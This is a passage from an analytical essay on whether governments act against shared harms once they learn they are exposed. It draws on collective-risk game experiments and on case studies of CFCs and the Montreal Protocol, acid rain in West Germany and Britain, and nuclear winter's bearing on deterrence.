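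In a third experiment, reported in *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues gave groups of four players £10 each and a joint target of £24. If a group missed the target, two of its players had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money and the other two had a 90% chance. Low-risk and high-risk players contributed similar amounts. But 76% of groups succeeded when a lottery assigned the risks, compared with 40% when the risks depended on scores in a task. The risks were the same in both cases, so the players were evidently also responding to something else, perhaps to whether the more vulnerable players seemed to deserve their position.

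### Bargaining over who pays

Mahajan, Kline and Tingley (2021), in *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity in Climate Change Bargaining*, had 182 undergraduates bargain in pairs. In the basic version, each player had 100 points, and the pair had to agree on how to split a cost of 100 points. After each rejected offer, there was a 25% chance that bargaining would end and both players would risk losing all their points. That risk was 20% after the first rejection and rose by ten percentage points with each further rejection. In the unequal version, one player's risk started at 5% and rose by five percentage points with each further rejection.

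The safer players were rather generous to their more vulnerable partners and did not exploit them. Yet pairs with unequal risks reached agreement notably less often. In the equal version, about half of the pairs had a deal by the third round. When risks were unequal but wealth was equal, the odds that a player would accept the opening offer were roughly half as high as in the equal version. The safer player always made that offer, so the more vulnerable player was the one who turned it down.

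The total harm differed here too, because the researchers lowered one player's risk and left the other's unchanged. The pair faced less danger overall, so they had less reason to hurry.

The results are probably mixed because a less exposed player can do harm only if the others need that player. In the bargaining game, nothing happens unless both players sign, so each is needed. In the German game, five players with €40 each could fund the whole €120 even if the sixth refused to contribute. The rich players in Burton-Chellew and colleagues' experiment may have been closer to indispensable, if they held enough of the money.

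Fairness may also have guided some groups. In the Vienna experiment, when players differed in both wealth and exposure, 80% said before learning their roles that the rich should pay more. Players agreed less about who should pay when only exposure differed. The Viennese players could also announce twice during the game how much they planned to pay. Such pledges made groups more successful in an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues.

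Results also differ between laboratories, and nobody has explained why. Groups of equal players succeeded 50% of the time in one study that Waichman and colleagues review, 60% in another and 87% in Burton-Chellew's. That spread is wider than most of the effects the researchers were looking for.

### Protection for those who can pay

None of these games let players buy private protection from the danger. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) added that option in a game with 7,504 students, by far the largest test of such protection.

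Each group had two rich players with 120 units and two poor ones with 80. Over ten rounds they could pay towards a public solution, which cost 160 units and protected all four, or a private one, which cost 60 and protected only the buyer. Anyone with neither at the end lost everything. The four players would have 240 units left between them if they paid only for the public solution, but 160 if they each bought private protection.

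Private protection cost 50% more than an equal share of the public solution, but it worked whatever the other players did. Nearly half of the players bought it, including 62% of the rich and 32% of the poor. The rich bought it more often than the poor in all 34 countries.

The public solution failed in 725 of the 1,876 groups, or 39%. Across all groups, 15.7% of poor players and 6.4% of rich ones ended with no protection. A successful public solution covered everybody, so all of these players were in groups where it failed. In those groups, about two in five poor players and one in six rich ones lost everything.

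In four out of five groups that reached the public target, at least one player had also bought private protection, which was then wasted. The average group finished with 86 units, about half of what it would have kept if every player had bought only private protection.

The prices help to explain who bought what. A rich player could pay 40 towards the public solution, buy private protection for 60 in case it failed, and still have 20 left. A poor player had to choose between the two, because paying 40 left too little for private protection. The rich also had more money to lose, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being able to afford protection from the effect of wanting it more.

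The 34-nation study also does not show how much the private option reduced contributions to the public solution, because every group had that option. The rich paid 31% of their money towards the public solution and the poor paid 40%, but the poor also gave a larger proportion in *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023), where players had no private option. Earlier Dutch experiments, reviewed in the 34-nation study, give better evidence that private solutions reduce support for public ones. Groups in those experiments were often willing to abolish the private option, and support for the public one then rose.

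The danger in this game threatened all the players, and they knew it. Yet a third of the poor players and most of the rich ones spent money on protecting only themselves. This suggests that evidence that a harm threatens every state may achieve little if rich states believe they can shield themselves, as some do when they adapt to a warmer climate.

Each extra unit that a group contributed to the public solution in the first round was associated with 11% higher odds of reaching the target, and each additional player who contributed more when the others had contributed more was associated with 56% higher odds. Both are correlations, but they are what one would expect in an assurance game.

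### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Players in all the group games knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. In an experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, they didn't. If players failed to avoid the threshold, all of them suffered, and none could buy protection.

When players knew where the threshold was, most groups paid enough to avoid crossing it. Uncertainty about how much they would lose if they crossed it made little difference. But when players knew only the range the threshold lay in, cooperation collapsed, as Barrett's model predicts when that range is wide.

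Barrett and Dannenberg think the same thing could happen in climate talks. Governments might recognise that it would be best to hold greenhouse gases at 350 parts per million, but propose a looser limit, pledge less than that limit requires and deliver less than they pledged. Concentrations could then pass 550 parts per million even if every government believed throughout that a catastrophe would harm its own people.

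Players who could not escape the harm still let it happen, because they could not tell whether their own payment would determine the outcome. This counts against a strong version of the claim.

### From students to governments

Nearly all of these players were students, and the sums were small. The average participant in the 34-nation experiment earned £5.20 for about half an hour. Mahajan and colleagues defend using students by arguing that they sometimes behave much like political elites, and that elites share many of the public's biases. They add, correctly, that any sample will reveal the effect of unequal risk if everyone responds to it in the same way. But it is unclear whether unequal risk affects students and finance ministers in the same way.

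There is some reason to think governments would be less generous than students in experiments. A student loses little by paying €4 more than self-interest requires, but a minister who did the equivalent would have to defend it to voters. Governments also decide as groups, and economists such as Charness and Sutter find that groups tend to make more self-interested choices than individuals. Reindl describes an experiment by Brick and Visser in which players acted either for their own countries, knowing how rich and vulnerable each country was, or without knowing whom they would represent. They failed more often when they acted for their own countries.

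Governments, however, have tools that most of these players lacked. They can negotiate for years, pay each other, and threaten to withhold trade. If a laboratory group fails because four strangers could not talk to each other, that is weak evidence that states, which can talk through their embassies, would fail too.

The players also learned their risks from an experimenter who had no reason to mislead them, whereas a government has to judge a scientific estimate that its own industries may dispute. Even so, Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that players who were more sceptical about real climate change cooperated less in the game.

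The largest gap is in how players respond to new evidence about their own risk. These experiments compare players who all knew their own exposure from the start. None first told players only the average loss and then revealed, halfway through, how much each would personally lose. Such an experiment would be cheap to run and would much more closely resemble what happens when a government learns that its own pollution is harming its own people.

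## Ozone and acid rain: emitters that found the harm at home

The US government went through something like this missing experiment in the 1970s and 1980s, when it learned in stages that a product of American industry would probably kill many Americans.

In 1971, scientists suggested that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. Three years later, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. According to Sunstein, the link to cancer made the danger to health clear from the start, and Americans reacted quickly. Shoppers cut demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as a propellant in all but essential uses, and US aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

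Grundmann (2012) notes in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* that nobody at the time had evidence that ozone had fallen, that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground or that anyone had been harmed. Americans gave up the sprays based on a theory, perhaps because the predicted harm was to their own skin and perhaps because spray cans are easy to do without. Most West European governments knew the same theory and did very little.

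American interest then faded. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

In 1985, researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. Sunstein credits this "hole", which grew to the size of the United States, with transforming the politics of the negotiations. But officials in Washington learned almost nothing from it about the danger to Americans. In a background paper among the cabinet papers from May 1987, officials wrote that nobody knew what had caused the hole or what it implied for the rest of the world (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987). Ground measurements showed no trend in ozone since 1960. Satellite measurements showed a decline since 1978, but a drifting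 sensor or a volcanic eruption might have explained it.

The most dramatic evidence of ozone loss came from Antarctica, which has no permanent inhabitants, but it seems to have moved people. This fits poorly with the claim that evidence about who bears a harm changes what states want.

### An estimate of American deaths

The evidence about Americans came from calculations by EPA's analysts. They projected how fast the use of CFCs would grow, used computer models of the atmosphere to estimate how much ozone would be lost, and then applied studies of sunlight and cancer. They estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would increase cases of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, by 1% to 2% and deaths from it by 0.8% to 1.5%. Melanoma was already killing about 5,000 Americans a year.

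In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987), one of the three members of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, compared the costs and benefits of a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut. On EPA's figures, this would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States, among people then alive and those born by 2075. Moore valued these lives at about $1.3 trillion, after discounting the later years, and put the cost of the controls at no more than $13 billion, so the benefits were about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would save 78,700 more lives, worth $106 billion.

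The calculation counted only American deaths. Moore gave no figure for deaths abroad, so the ratio would have been the same however many there were.

The economists at the Council of Economic Advisers had changed their minds. In their talking points for a meeting with President Reagan that June, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), they began by admitting that they had been sceptical because environmentalists had too often cried wolf. After examining the best available data, they now supported a strong treaty. This is good evidence that officials changed their position after seeing an estimate of harm at home. But they had also seen estimates of very low costs, and we can't tell which persuaded them.

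### Why acting alone paid at first

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) included a case in which only the United States cut its CFC use. The table gives EPA's figures as Sunstein reports them, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US alone follows the treaty's rules | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
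| The treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, Americans would have gained about $65 for every dollar they spent. In the earlier model's terms, the American share of the harm prevented (sH) was far greater than the cost of the cut (c), so the United States had reason to act even if no other country did.

By cutting CFCs alone, the United States could only have delayed the loss of ozone by a few decades. Its cuts would have prevented about a third of the loss by 2050, but only one percentage point out of fifty by 2100, because growth in other countries' use of CFCs would have far outweighed them. The delay would still have been worth a great deal, since fewer Americans would have developed cancer in the meantime, but saving the ozone layer required other countries to make cuts too. The treaty was worth $2.2 trillion more to Americans than acting alone and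 cost them nothing extra.

The table omits a fourth outcome, in which everyone else cuts and the United States does not. The United States would have preferred that outcome only if it believed its own cuts would add less than $21 billion in benefits to those from the other countries' cuts. That is hard to believe, because it still used 27% of the world's CFCs. So the United States was probably not in a prisoner's dilemma, as Sunstein also concludes.

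EPA may have overstated the benefits of the cuts, but even if it had overstated the benefits of the United States acting alone sixtyfold, the cuts would still have paid for themselves. EPA counted cancers as far ahead as 2165, and sceptics in the administration objected that the projections ignored future changes in medicine and behaviour. Sunstein also reports a rough estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, that puts the benefits for the entire world up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what EPA expected for the United States alone. The different end dates probably explain much of the gap. Sunstein knows of no systematic analysis from the late 1980s that concluded against the treaty.

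### Hats and sunglasses

In May 1987 the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, suggested that the government could instead urge people to protect themselves from the sun. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* that conservationists promptly nicknamed this the "Ray-Ban Plan" and that several groups called for Hodel's resignation. A White House official told the paper the idea was "not a serious option".

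Hodel was proposing that each American spend a little on sun protection while the ozone layer went on thinning. The idea was more reasonable than its reception suggests. Moore's estimate of a million deaths assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, and officials acknowledged in the cabinet's background paper that such changes could reduce skin cancer.

David Doniger, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, objected that crops and wildlife would not wear hats and sunglasses. The Council of Economic Advisers had already noted that such protection costs more than it seems to, because people highly value being able to go outside without covering up.

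The low cost of cutting CFCs was an even bigger obstacle to Hodel's plan. Even if hats and sun cream had cost nothing and prevented nine in ten deaths, preventing the rest would still have been worth about $130 billion, ten times Moore's highest estimate of what the cuts would cost. A government facing an expensive cut might have found the same partial protection much more attractive. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that ozone depletion was a non-excludable harm.

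### A harm that was far from equal

Ozone depletion threatened every country in some way, but skin cancer dominated the American calculation. That harm did not fall evenly, because skin pigment protects against many skin cancers. Officials wrote in the background paper that developing countries that wanted to use CFCs were unlikely to give these cancers great weight, and Sunstein suggests something similar about countries where most people have dark skin.

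The other effects, such as cataracts and damage to crops and fisheries, could reach everyone, but governments knew least about them. The officials described knowledge of the risks to crops as extremely limited, and Moore put no figure on any of these effects.

Ozone loss also varies with latitude. According to *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994), governments learned that the polar regions were losing disproportionately more ozone only after they had concluded the Montreal Protocol. On this point they negotiated behind a veil of uncertainty like the one in the models of treaties, and this may have made agreement easier.

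Developing countries still needed persuading. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years before they had to start cutting it by half. They also received money from a fund that began with $400 million. American officials had worried that such concessions could double the ceiling on world production if countries used them fully.

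Even if the United States had paid the initial $400 million alone, it would have spent less than a five-thousandth of the $2.2 trillion that EPA estimated other countries' participation was worth to Americans.

When developing countries opposed a faster timetable in 1989, they cited the cost of substitutes and scientific uncertainty, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The explanation that their position depended on skin colour was a guess by American officials, and it would be rash to rely on it. These countries were poor and had done little of the damage, so they might well have asked for money even if their people had been as exposed as Americans.

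Ozone is a poor test of how governments respond to universal harm, because the countries whose cuts mattered most in 1987 were also among the most exposed. They were mostly rich, and their largely light-skinned populations were more vulnerable to skin cancer. Countries whose use was growing fast, and would matter later, received more time and some money. Every country has since ratified the treaty (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024), including many that probably had little to fear from skin cancer.

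### Courts, competitors and cheap substitutes

By 1987 the United States might well have had to cut its CFCs further even without a treaty. An environmental group had sued EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to publish a proposed decision on further rules by 1 December. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action. In a memorandum to Reagan that June, the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, warned that Congress and the courts might require American cuts if the talks failed. Cuts by the United States alone would not save the ozone layer and would put American firms at a disadvantage.

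So Reagan was partly choosing between cutting alone and cutting with others. On EPA's figures, the treaty was much better for public health, but an official who cared only about American manufacturers would also have preferred it.

In the 1970s a senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told senators that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative". In 1986, after the industry had made progress with substitutes, the company supported an international freeze on CFCs. It had commercial reasons to do so. CFCs were not especially profitable, and Sunstein thinks American producers probably expected to beat foreign rivals in the market for replacements. European officials suspected that the American companies had already developed some replacements in secret.

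This helps explain why American industry resisted so little, but DuPont had asked only for a freeze, and Reagan agreed to seek a 50 percent cut. DuPont resisted a complete end to production until March 1988, six months after governments had agreed on the treaty.

The low cost of cutting CFCs is a stronger rival explanation. EPA found that measures costing less than 15 cents per kilogram could cut American use by about 30% in the short term. DuPont expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, but CFCs were a very small part of the total cost of most products. The ozone case therefore doesn't show what the United States would have done about the same million deaths if preventing them had cost a hundred times as much.

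Reagan also told the negotiators to seek trade restrictions against countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) credits Montreal's success partly to credible sanctions. Such a threat can make a reluctant government prefer to join even if it expects little harm at home. But it can't explain why the United States wanted a treaty, since the United States was among the countries seeking the restrictions.

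### Did the calculation decide anything?

Scholars disagree about how much Moore's figures mattered. Grundmann argues that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive, and that a coalition of scientists and officials in EPA, the State Department and other agencies won the treaty despite Reagan's long resistance. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, holds that economic arguments played a significant role. The National Security Archive tends to agree with DeCanio, and quotes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who called the study a "major break" in the debate.

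The dates suggest that Moore's memorandum played a modest role. He wrote it six months after November 1986, when the American delegation began working from instructions that allowed for eventual cuts of up to 95%. By the spring of 1987 several departments were trying to undo this position, and Moore gave its defenders an argument.

On 18 June, after meeting his cabinet, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had approved a second cut of 30% that would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted against it. Only the EPA and the State Department had recommended this. Six other departments and offices wanted a majority vote first, and three wanted no second cut scheduled. Nobody has established what persuaded him. The Secretary of State, George Shultz, had lobbied hard, and Time suggests that environmental issues had become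 personal for Reagan, who had had skin cancer.

In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Magraw draws on his years as a US official to argue that American positions result from bargaining between agencies with different mandates and values. He was writing mainly about climate policy, but the ozone papers fit his description quite well.

These objections weaken cost-benefit analysis more than they weaken the idea that exposure matters. EPA officials did not need a dollar value for each life to be alarmed by a million American deaths, and the public could worry about skin cancer without seeing any figures.

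### Britain resists, then changes sides

Britons are about as vulnerable to sunlight as Americans, and their government had access to the same science. Yet in the negotiations Britain joined France and Italy in urging other countries to wait and learn more, rather than siding with the United States. Exposure alone therefore does not explain the positions countries took.

Britain earned a good deal of foreign currency from exporting CFCs. In one respect, its cuts would have been easier than America's. The United States had already given up CFC sprays and had to find savings in refrigeration and foam, whereas European countries could start with spray cans, for which substitutes already existed. But much of the loss would have fallen on Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers, which had great influence with the British government.

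British ministers also doubted the evidence, perhaps because doubt was convenient, and European leaders dismissed the American warnings as scare-mongering. A government that believes the harm is speculative will not feel exposed to it, even if its voters are fair-skinned, and a government with an industry to protect has a reason to keep believing that.

In 1988 a panel set up by NASA found that the ozone layer was thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, where most CFC producers were. That September the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out of CFCs, which the *Los Angeles Times* (*The Nation*, 1988) described as a major policy change. By 1990 Britain and the rest of the European Community had agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

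Governments measured ozone losses over their own territory and then wanted much stricter rules, which seems to support the claim. But the cost of accepting those rules was falling at the same time. DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, and ICI had realised it could profit from the new chemicals. Grundmann adds that Britain had already lost the argument within the European Community, where opposition to a treaty weakened after Greens entered the West German parliament, and that Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, took up environmental causes only later. Any of these could have changed Britain's position. Its earlier resistance is more informative, because it shows that a rich and exposed country could still hold out when an important company stood to lose.

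### Acid rain in West Germany and Britain

Acid rain offers a cleaner comparison, because two large emitters of the same pollutant came to different views about where it was doing damage.

Scandinavian governments complained for years that sulphur from other countries was acidifying their lakes. By 1979 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had published measurements of air pollution crossing European borders. West Germany and Britain, the main producers of sulphur dioxide in western Europe, still saw little reason to make large cuts. West Germany reversed its position in 1982, after Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged.

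The West German government had known for years of serious harm abroad and done little about it, and it changed course when it learned of harm at home. This case matches the test set out at the start much more closely than anything in the ozone story. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta mention no fall in the cost of cutting sulphur that would explain the timing.

The German case is still an imperfect test. Damage to German forests added to the total harm as well as to Germany's part of it, although damage in Scandinavia had been adding to the total for years without the same effect. The Greens were also on their way into parliament, though dying forests must have helped them get there. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also found that the hope of selling equipment for cleaning up emissions was one reason countries favoured stricter rules on acid rain. That prospect may have appealed to Germany, which had many engineering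 firms.

Britain did not change its position. Prevailing westerly winds carried much of its sulphur over the sea towards its neighbours. According to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983), British officials did not believe that acidification was a serious problem in Britain, despite reports that it might be affecting some lakes there.

In 1985, governments meeting in Helsinki agreed a protocol to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount crossing their borders by at least 30% from 1980 levels. Britain's environment department was willing to sign, but Thatcher overruled it.

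Cost probably mattered here too, since a dispute over the base year is at least partly about how much more a government will have to pay. Britain objected to 1980 as the base year because it could easily have met the target if the base year had been in the early 1970s. The US Interior Department made a similar complaint about ozone when it asked for credit for the American ban on aerosols, but Reagan turned down the request.

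States exposed to pollution sometimes paid for emission cuts in other countries. Finland was willing to pay to control pollution in neighbouring parts of Russia because it was damaging Finland's environment. Finland could not remove that harm by cutting its own emissions, and Russia evidently had less reason to act.

### How well vulnerability and cost predicted positions

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested their scheme, which sorts countries by vulnerability and cost, on the ozone and acid rain negotiations. For ozone, they measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates, and the predictions largely held, but two important countries did not fit. The scheme classed the United States as an intermediate (vulnerable but facing high costs) and West Germany as a dragger, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks.

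Falling costs may account for some of this. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries became more willing to accept demanding rules on ozone as cutting CFCs became cheaper. West Germany followed this pattern when it later decided to phase out CFCs by 1995, having concluded that alternatives were close to commercially practical for nearly all uses.

For acid rain, the scheme explained only the pushers' behaviour well. Countries in the other three groups were mostly passive about sulphur during the 1980s and early 1990s, although the scheme predicted that some would do more than others.

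The only countries that reliably pushed for strict rules were those with both a reason to act and a cheap way to do so. The bystanders could have cut sulphur cheaply but had little to fear from it, and they stayed passive. The intermediates had plenty to fear but faced high costs, and they stayed passive too. Neither vulnerability nor low cost was enough on its own, which counts against some critics' suggestion to drop vulnerability and explain everything by cost.

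The acid rain test also has a timing problem. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta classified countries for a 1985 protocol using data published in 1991 on how much acid each country's soils and waters could tolerate. They argue that the later data still gave a fair picture of 1985 because earlier cuts had not greatly improved the environment. That is reasonable for measuring damage, but the data don't show what countries knew about the damage at the time. West Germany's soils were probably about as sensitive in 1978 as in 1982, but what Germans knew about their forests changed between those years.

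## Nuclear winter: an attack that would harm the attacker

Nobody has seen a nuclear winter, whereas Germans could see what acid rain had done to their forests. The evidence for nuclear winter comes from computer models of fire, smoke and weather, and governments have had to decide how far to trust them.

In theory, nuclear winter should be a very good case for the claim. All nine nuclear-armed states are in the Northern Hemisphere, where models predict the worst cooling, so the countries that could cause the harm would also be among its main victims.

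### From burning cities to failed harvests

The idea became famous in late 1983, when Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study in *Science*, usually called TTAPS after the authors' initials. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan explained the results to general readers and set out their implications for strategy.

An attacker would use ground-level explosions against missile silos, and these throw up fine dust that adds to the soot from burning cities. The soot and dust absorb sunlight and warm the air around them. This warming changes the winds, which could carry the particles across the equator within weeks.

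The researchers ran several dozen scenarios, and Sagan describes five of them. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, about 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

| Scenario | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities or industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline war | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
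| Military targets only, pessimistic assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| Very large war, pessimistic assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

Even the mildest of these cooled the northern continents by roughly 10°C, about as much as an ice age, though for months or a few years instead of millennia. A fall of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and a fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out wheat and maize in the United States even if every farm and railway still worked.

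The attack on cities surprised the researchers most. It used only 0.8% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, yet it cut average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere to a few per cent of normal. The loss of daylight depended more on how much of the targets would burn than on the explosive power used.

Sagan also reported a rough threshold above which the effects on the climate grew quickly with more explosions, rather than changing little. He put it at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large ground-level explosions at places such as missile silos. For the mixture of weapons that existed at the time, he used a range of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meaning those intended for each other's homelands.

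### What self-harm adds to deterrence

Under ordinary nuclear deterrence, a state does not attack because it fears retaliation. The harm it expects therefore depends on what its victim can and will do in response. A state that could destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack would have much less to fear, and strategists worried that either side might be tempted to try.

Sagan argued that such an attack could ruin the attacker "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". Winds would carry the cold to the country that launched the missiles.

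Suppose, using invented numbers, that a surprise attack would bring the attacker 20 units of benefit and retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. If the attack leaves only a 10% chance of retaliation, the expected harm is 10, so the attacker expects a net gain of 10. If smoke from the attack also does the attacker 30 units of harm, it has a net loss of 10 even if retaliation is impossible.

A government that had ranked "only we attack" above "nobody attacks" would now reverse the two. The science need not be certain for this to happen. A one-in-three chance of a winter that does 90 units of harm has the same expected loss as a certain winter that does 30.

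Sagan tried to show that a serious first strike would be large enough to cause a nuclear winter. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each side also had bomber bases, submarine ports and command posts. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or 2,200 to 4,500 in all, which is above his general threshold of 500 to 2,000.

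But this was the weakest part of the science. A strike on silos would mostly involve ground-level explosions away from cities. Sagan's own threshold for a nuclear winter from such explosions was 2,000 to 3,000, so a small first strike might not cross it. He relied on some targets being so close to forests or towns that hitting them would start great fires, which he thought likely in Europe and Asia. His argument was stronger if the victim retaliated, because even 500 surviving warheads fired at cities could be enough for a nuclear winter. In that case, though, the attacker would already be suffering the retaliation that ordinary deterrence threatens.

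Sagan thought it hopeless for an attacker to rely on shelters, because a family would need to stay in one for months and would come out to ruined farmland. American grain stores might have fed the population for more than a year, but he doubted that anyone could distribute the grain in the cold and dark. If he was right, the countries that fought the war would be almost unable to protect themselves from the harm.

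### The Pentagon finds its policy sound

Congress ordered the Defense Department to report on what the findings meant for American policy. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied in March 1985 with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted that smoke and dust from a major war could cool the Northern Hemisphere. He concluded that deterrence, arms control and missile defence all remained "fundamentally sound".

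Much of his report is about uncertainty, and some of its objections were sound. The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it had no oceans to keep the coasts warm, and it spread the smoke over the whole hemisphere at once. A more detailed study of fires outside cities, at 3,500 hypothetical targets, found 30 times less smoke than TTAPS in July and almost 300 times less in January. This matters for Sagan's scenario of a victim that doesn't retaliate, because a strike on remote silos would mainly burn grass and woodland. An advisory board told the department that the evidence was as consistent with no long-term effect as with months of below-freezing temperatures.

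It is less clear that the uncertainty supported the conclusion. Weinberger noted that the department had studied several global effects of nuclear war in earlier years. Each time, it had decided that the basic policy would be right even if the effect proved very widespread and severe. If so, better evidence could hardly have changed the policy.

He also rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter would hold back the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody could be sure Soviet leaders believed in it, and he thought they treated the subject as propaganda. This is a serious problem for Sagan's argument, because if only one government believes that an attack would ruin the attacker, only that government has a new reason for restraint.

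The CIA took a similar view of Soviet science in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, which described the work as unconvincing and almost entirely reliant on American ideas, data and models. The agency had no evidence that the researchers were working with the organisations that designed Soviet nuclear weapons. Sagan, by contrast, had thanked his Soviet colleagues for independent confirmation. Borrowed research can still persuade a government if its leaders trust the scientists who present it.

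Some officials in the Pentagon and NATO privately saw that the nuclear winter findings could have large effects on nuclear policy, and so played them down in public, according to *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), a review of declassified papers for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. NATO also stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war.

This supports the claim indirectly, because officials would have had little reason to play down the findings unless they expected them to change what allies and voters wanted. But Malhotra and Jaworek know of no sign that the wider consequences of nuclear war ever affected American plans for using the weapons.

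### Hawks, doves and smaller weapons

People who already disagreed about nuclear weapons went on disagreeing after the nuclear winter findings. Rueter and Kalil reviewed the debate in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991) and found that both hawks and doves had responded ideologically. Hawks used the findings to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defence. Doves used them to argue for arms control, disarmament, or relying only on the threat of mutual destruction. A middle group was more flexible. Several well-known books on nuclear strategy from these years, including Weinberger's memoir, did not discuss nuclear winter.

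*Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) argues that political interests also seem to have influenced the scientific debate, including how much attention the effect received, some of the assumptions in the models, and the criticisms of them.

The hawks' proposals were a logical response to the evidence. If a large attack would harm the attacker, a government can give up the attack or look for a way to attack without harming itself. Sagan anticipated the second response. Missiles were becoming accurate enough to land within about 40 metres of a target, and engineers were working on warheads that would burrow into the ground before exploding. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres down would dig a crater about 60 metres across, so a small burrowing warhead could destroy a silo while starting few fires. Several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter.

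Sagan called these weapons the perfect first-strike weapon for a world that believed in TTAPS. They would remove the attacker's share of the harm but not the victim's. He also feared a long changeover in which both sides had enough new weapons to alarm each other and enough old ones to ruin the climate.

Weinberger welcomed the trend towards accuracy. He noted that the total yield of the American stockpile had fallen by nearly a factor of four in about 20 years, and he denied that the United States aimed at civilian populations. But many factories, ports and command posts are in cities, so attacking them would burn the cities anyway. And in the TTAPS scenarios, a thousand fairly small explosions over cities darkened the sky more than 3,000 megatons aimed at silos. Using smaller warheads reduces the risk of nuclear winter only if they are very small or explode far from anything that burns.

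Rueter and Kalil note that the Pentagon did not adopt the changes some strategists had proposed. It still wanted large warheads and still planned for attacks on cities.

Self-harm also creates a problem for a state trying to deter an attack. Retaliation makes smoke too, so a victim that fears a nuclear winter has a reason not to retaliate. J. J. Gertler, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, raised this problem in a January 1985 paper that Malhotra and Jaworek describe. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. Gertler warned that the Soviet government might risk an invasion with non-nuclear forces if it believed Americans were too afraid of a nuclear winter to keep that promise.

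Extending the earlier example, suppose an attack is too small to cause a nuclear winter. It is again worth 20 to the attacker, but carries a 50% chance of retaliation that would do 100 in harm. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain, so the attacker holds back. If fear of a nuclear winter cuts the chance of retaliation to 10%, the expected loss falls to 10 and the attack becomes worthwhile. A large attack whose smoke does the attacker another 30 in harm would still not be worthwhile. The discovery of nuclear winter could therefore make small attacks more tempting, even though it makes large ones less so.

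Sagan doubted that anyone would rely on an attack too small to affect the climate, because it would leave most of the victim's weapons intact and the victim very angry. That seems right for the two superpowers, but it is less reassuring for a country with few weapons. Sagan thought an attacker might be able to destroy all the land-based forces of Britain, France or China without affecting the climate, though he expected the British and French missile submarines to prevent such an attack.

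Gertler wanted American leaders to know how every nuclear weapon they might order fired would be likely to affect the United States. He also wanted them to persuade the Soviet Union to take nuclear winter seriously, since he thought it would be dangerous for only one side to change its policy.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

In February 1985 an interviewer asked President Reagan whether his proposed missile defence would protect cities or only missile sites. Reagan replied that many reputable scientists were saying a nuclear war might end in "no victory for anyone" (Reagan Library transcript, 1985). He recalled that a volcano had once brought snow in July, asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do, and said a nuclear winter was "possible".

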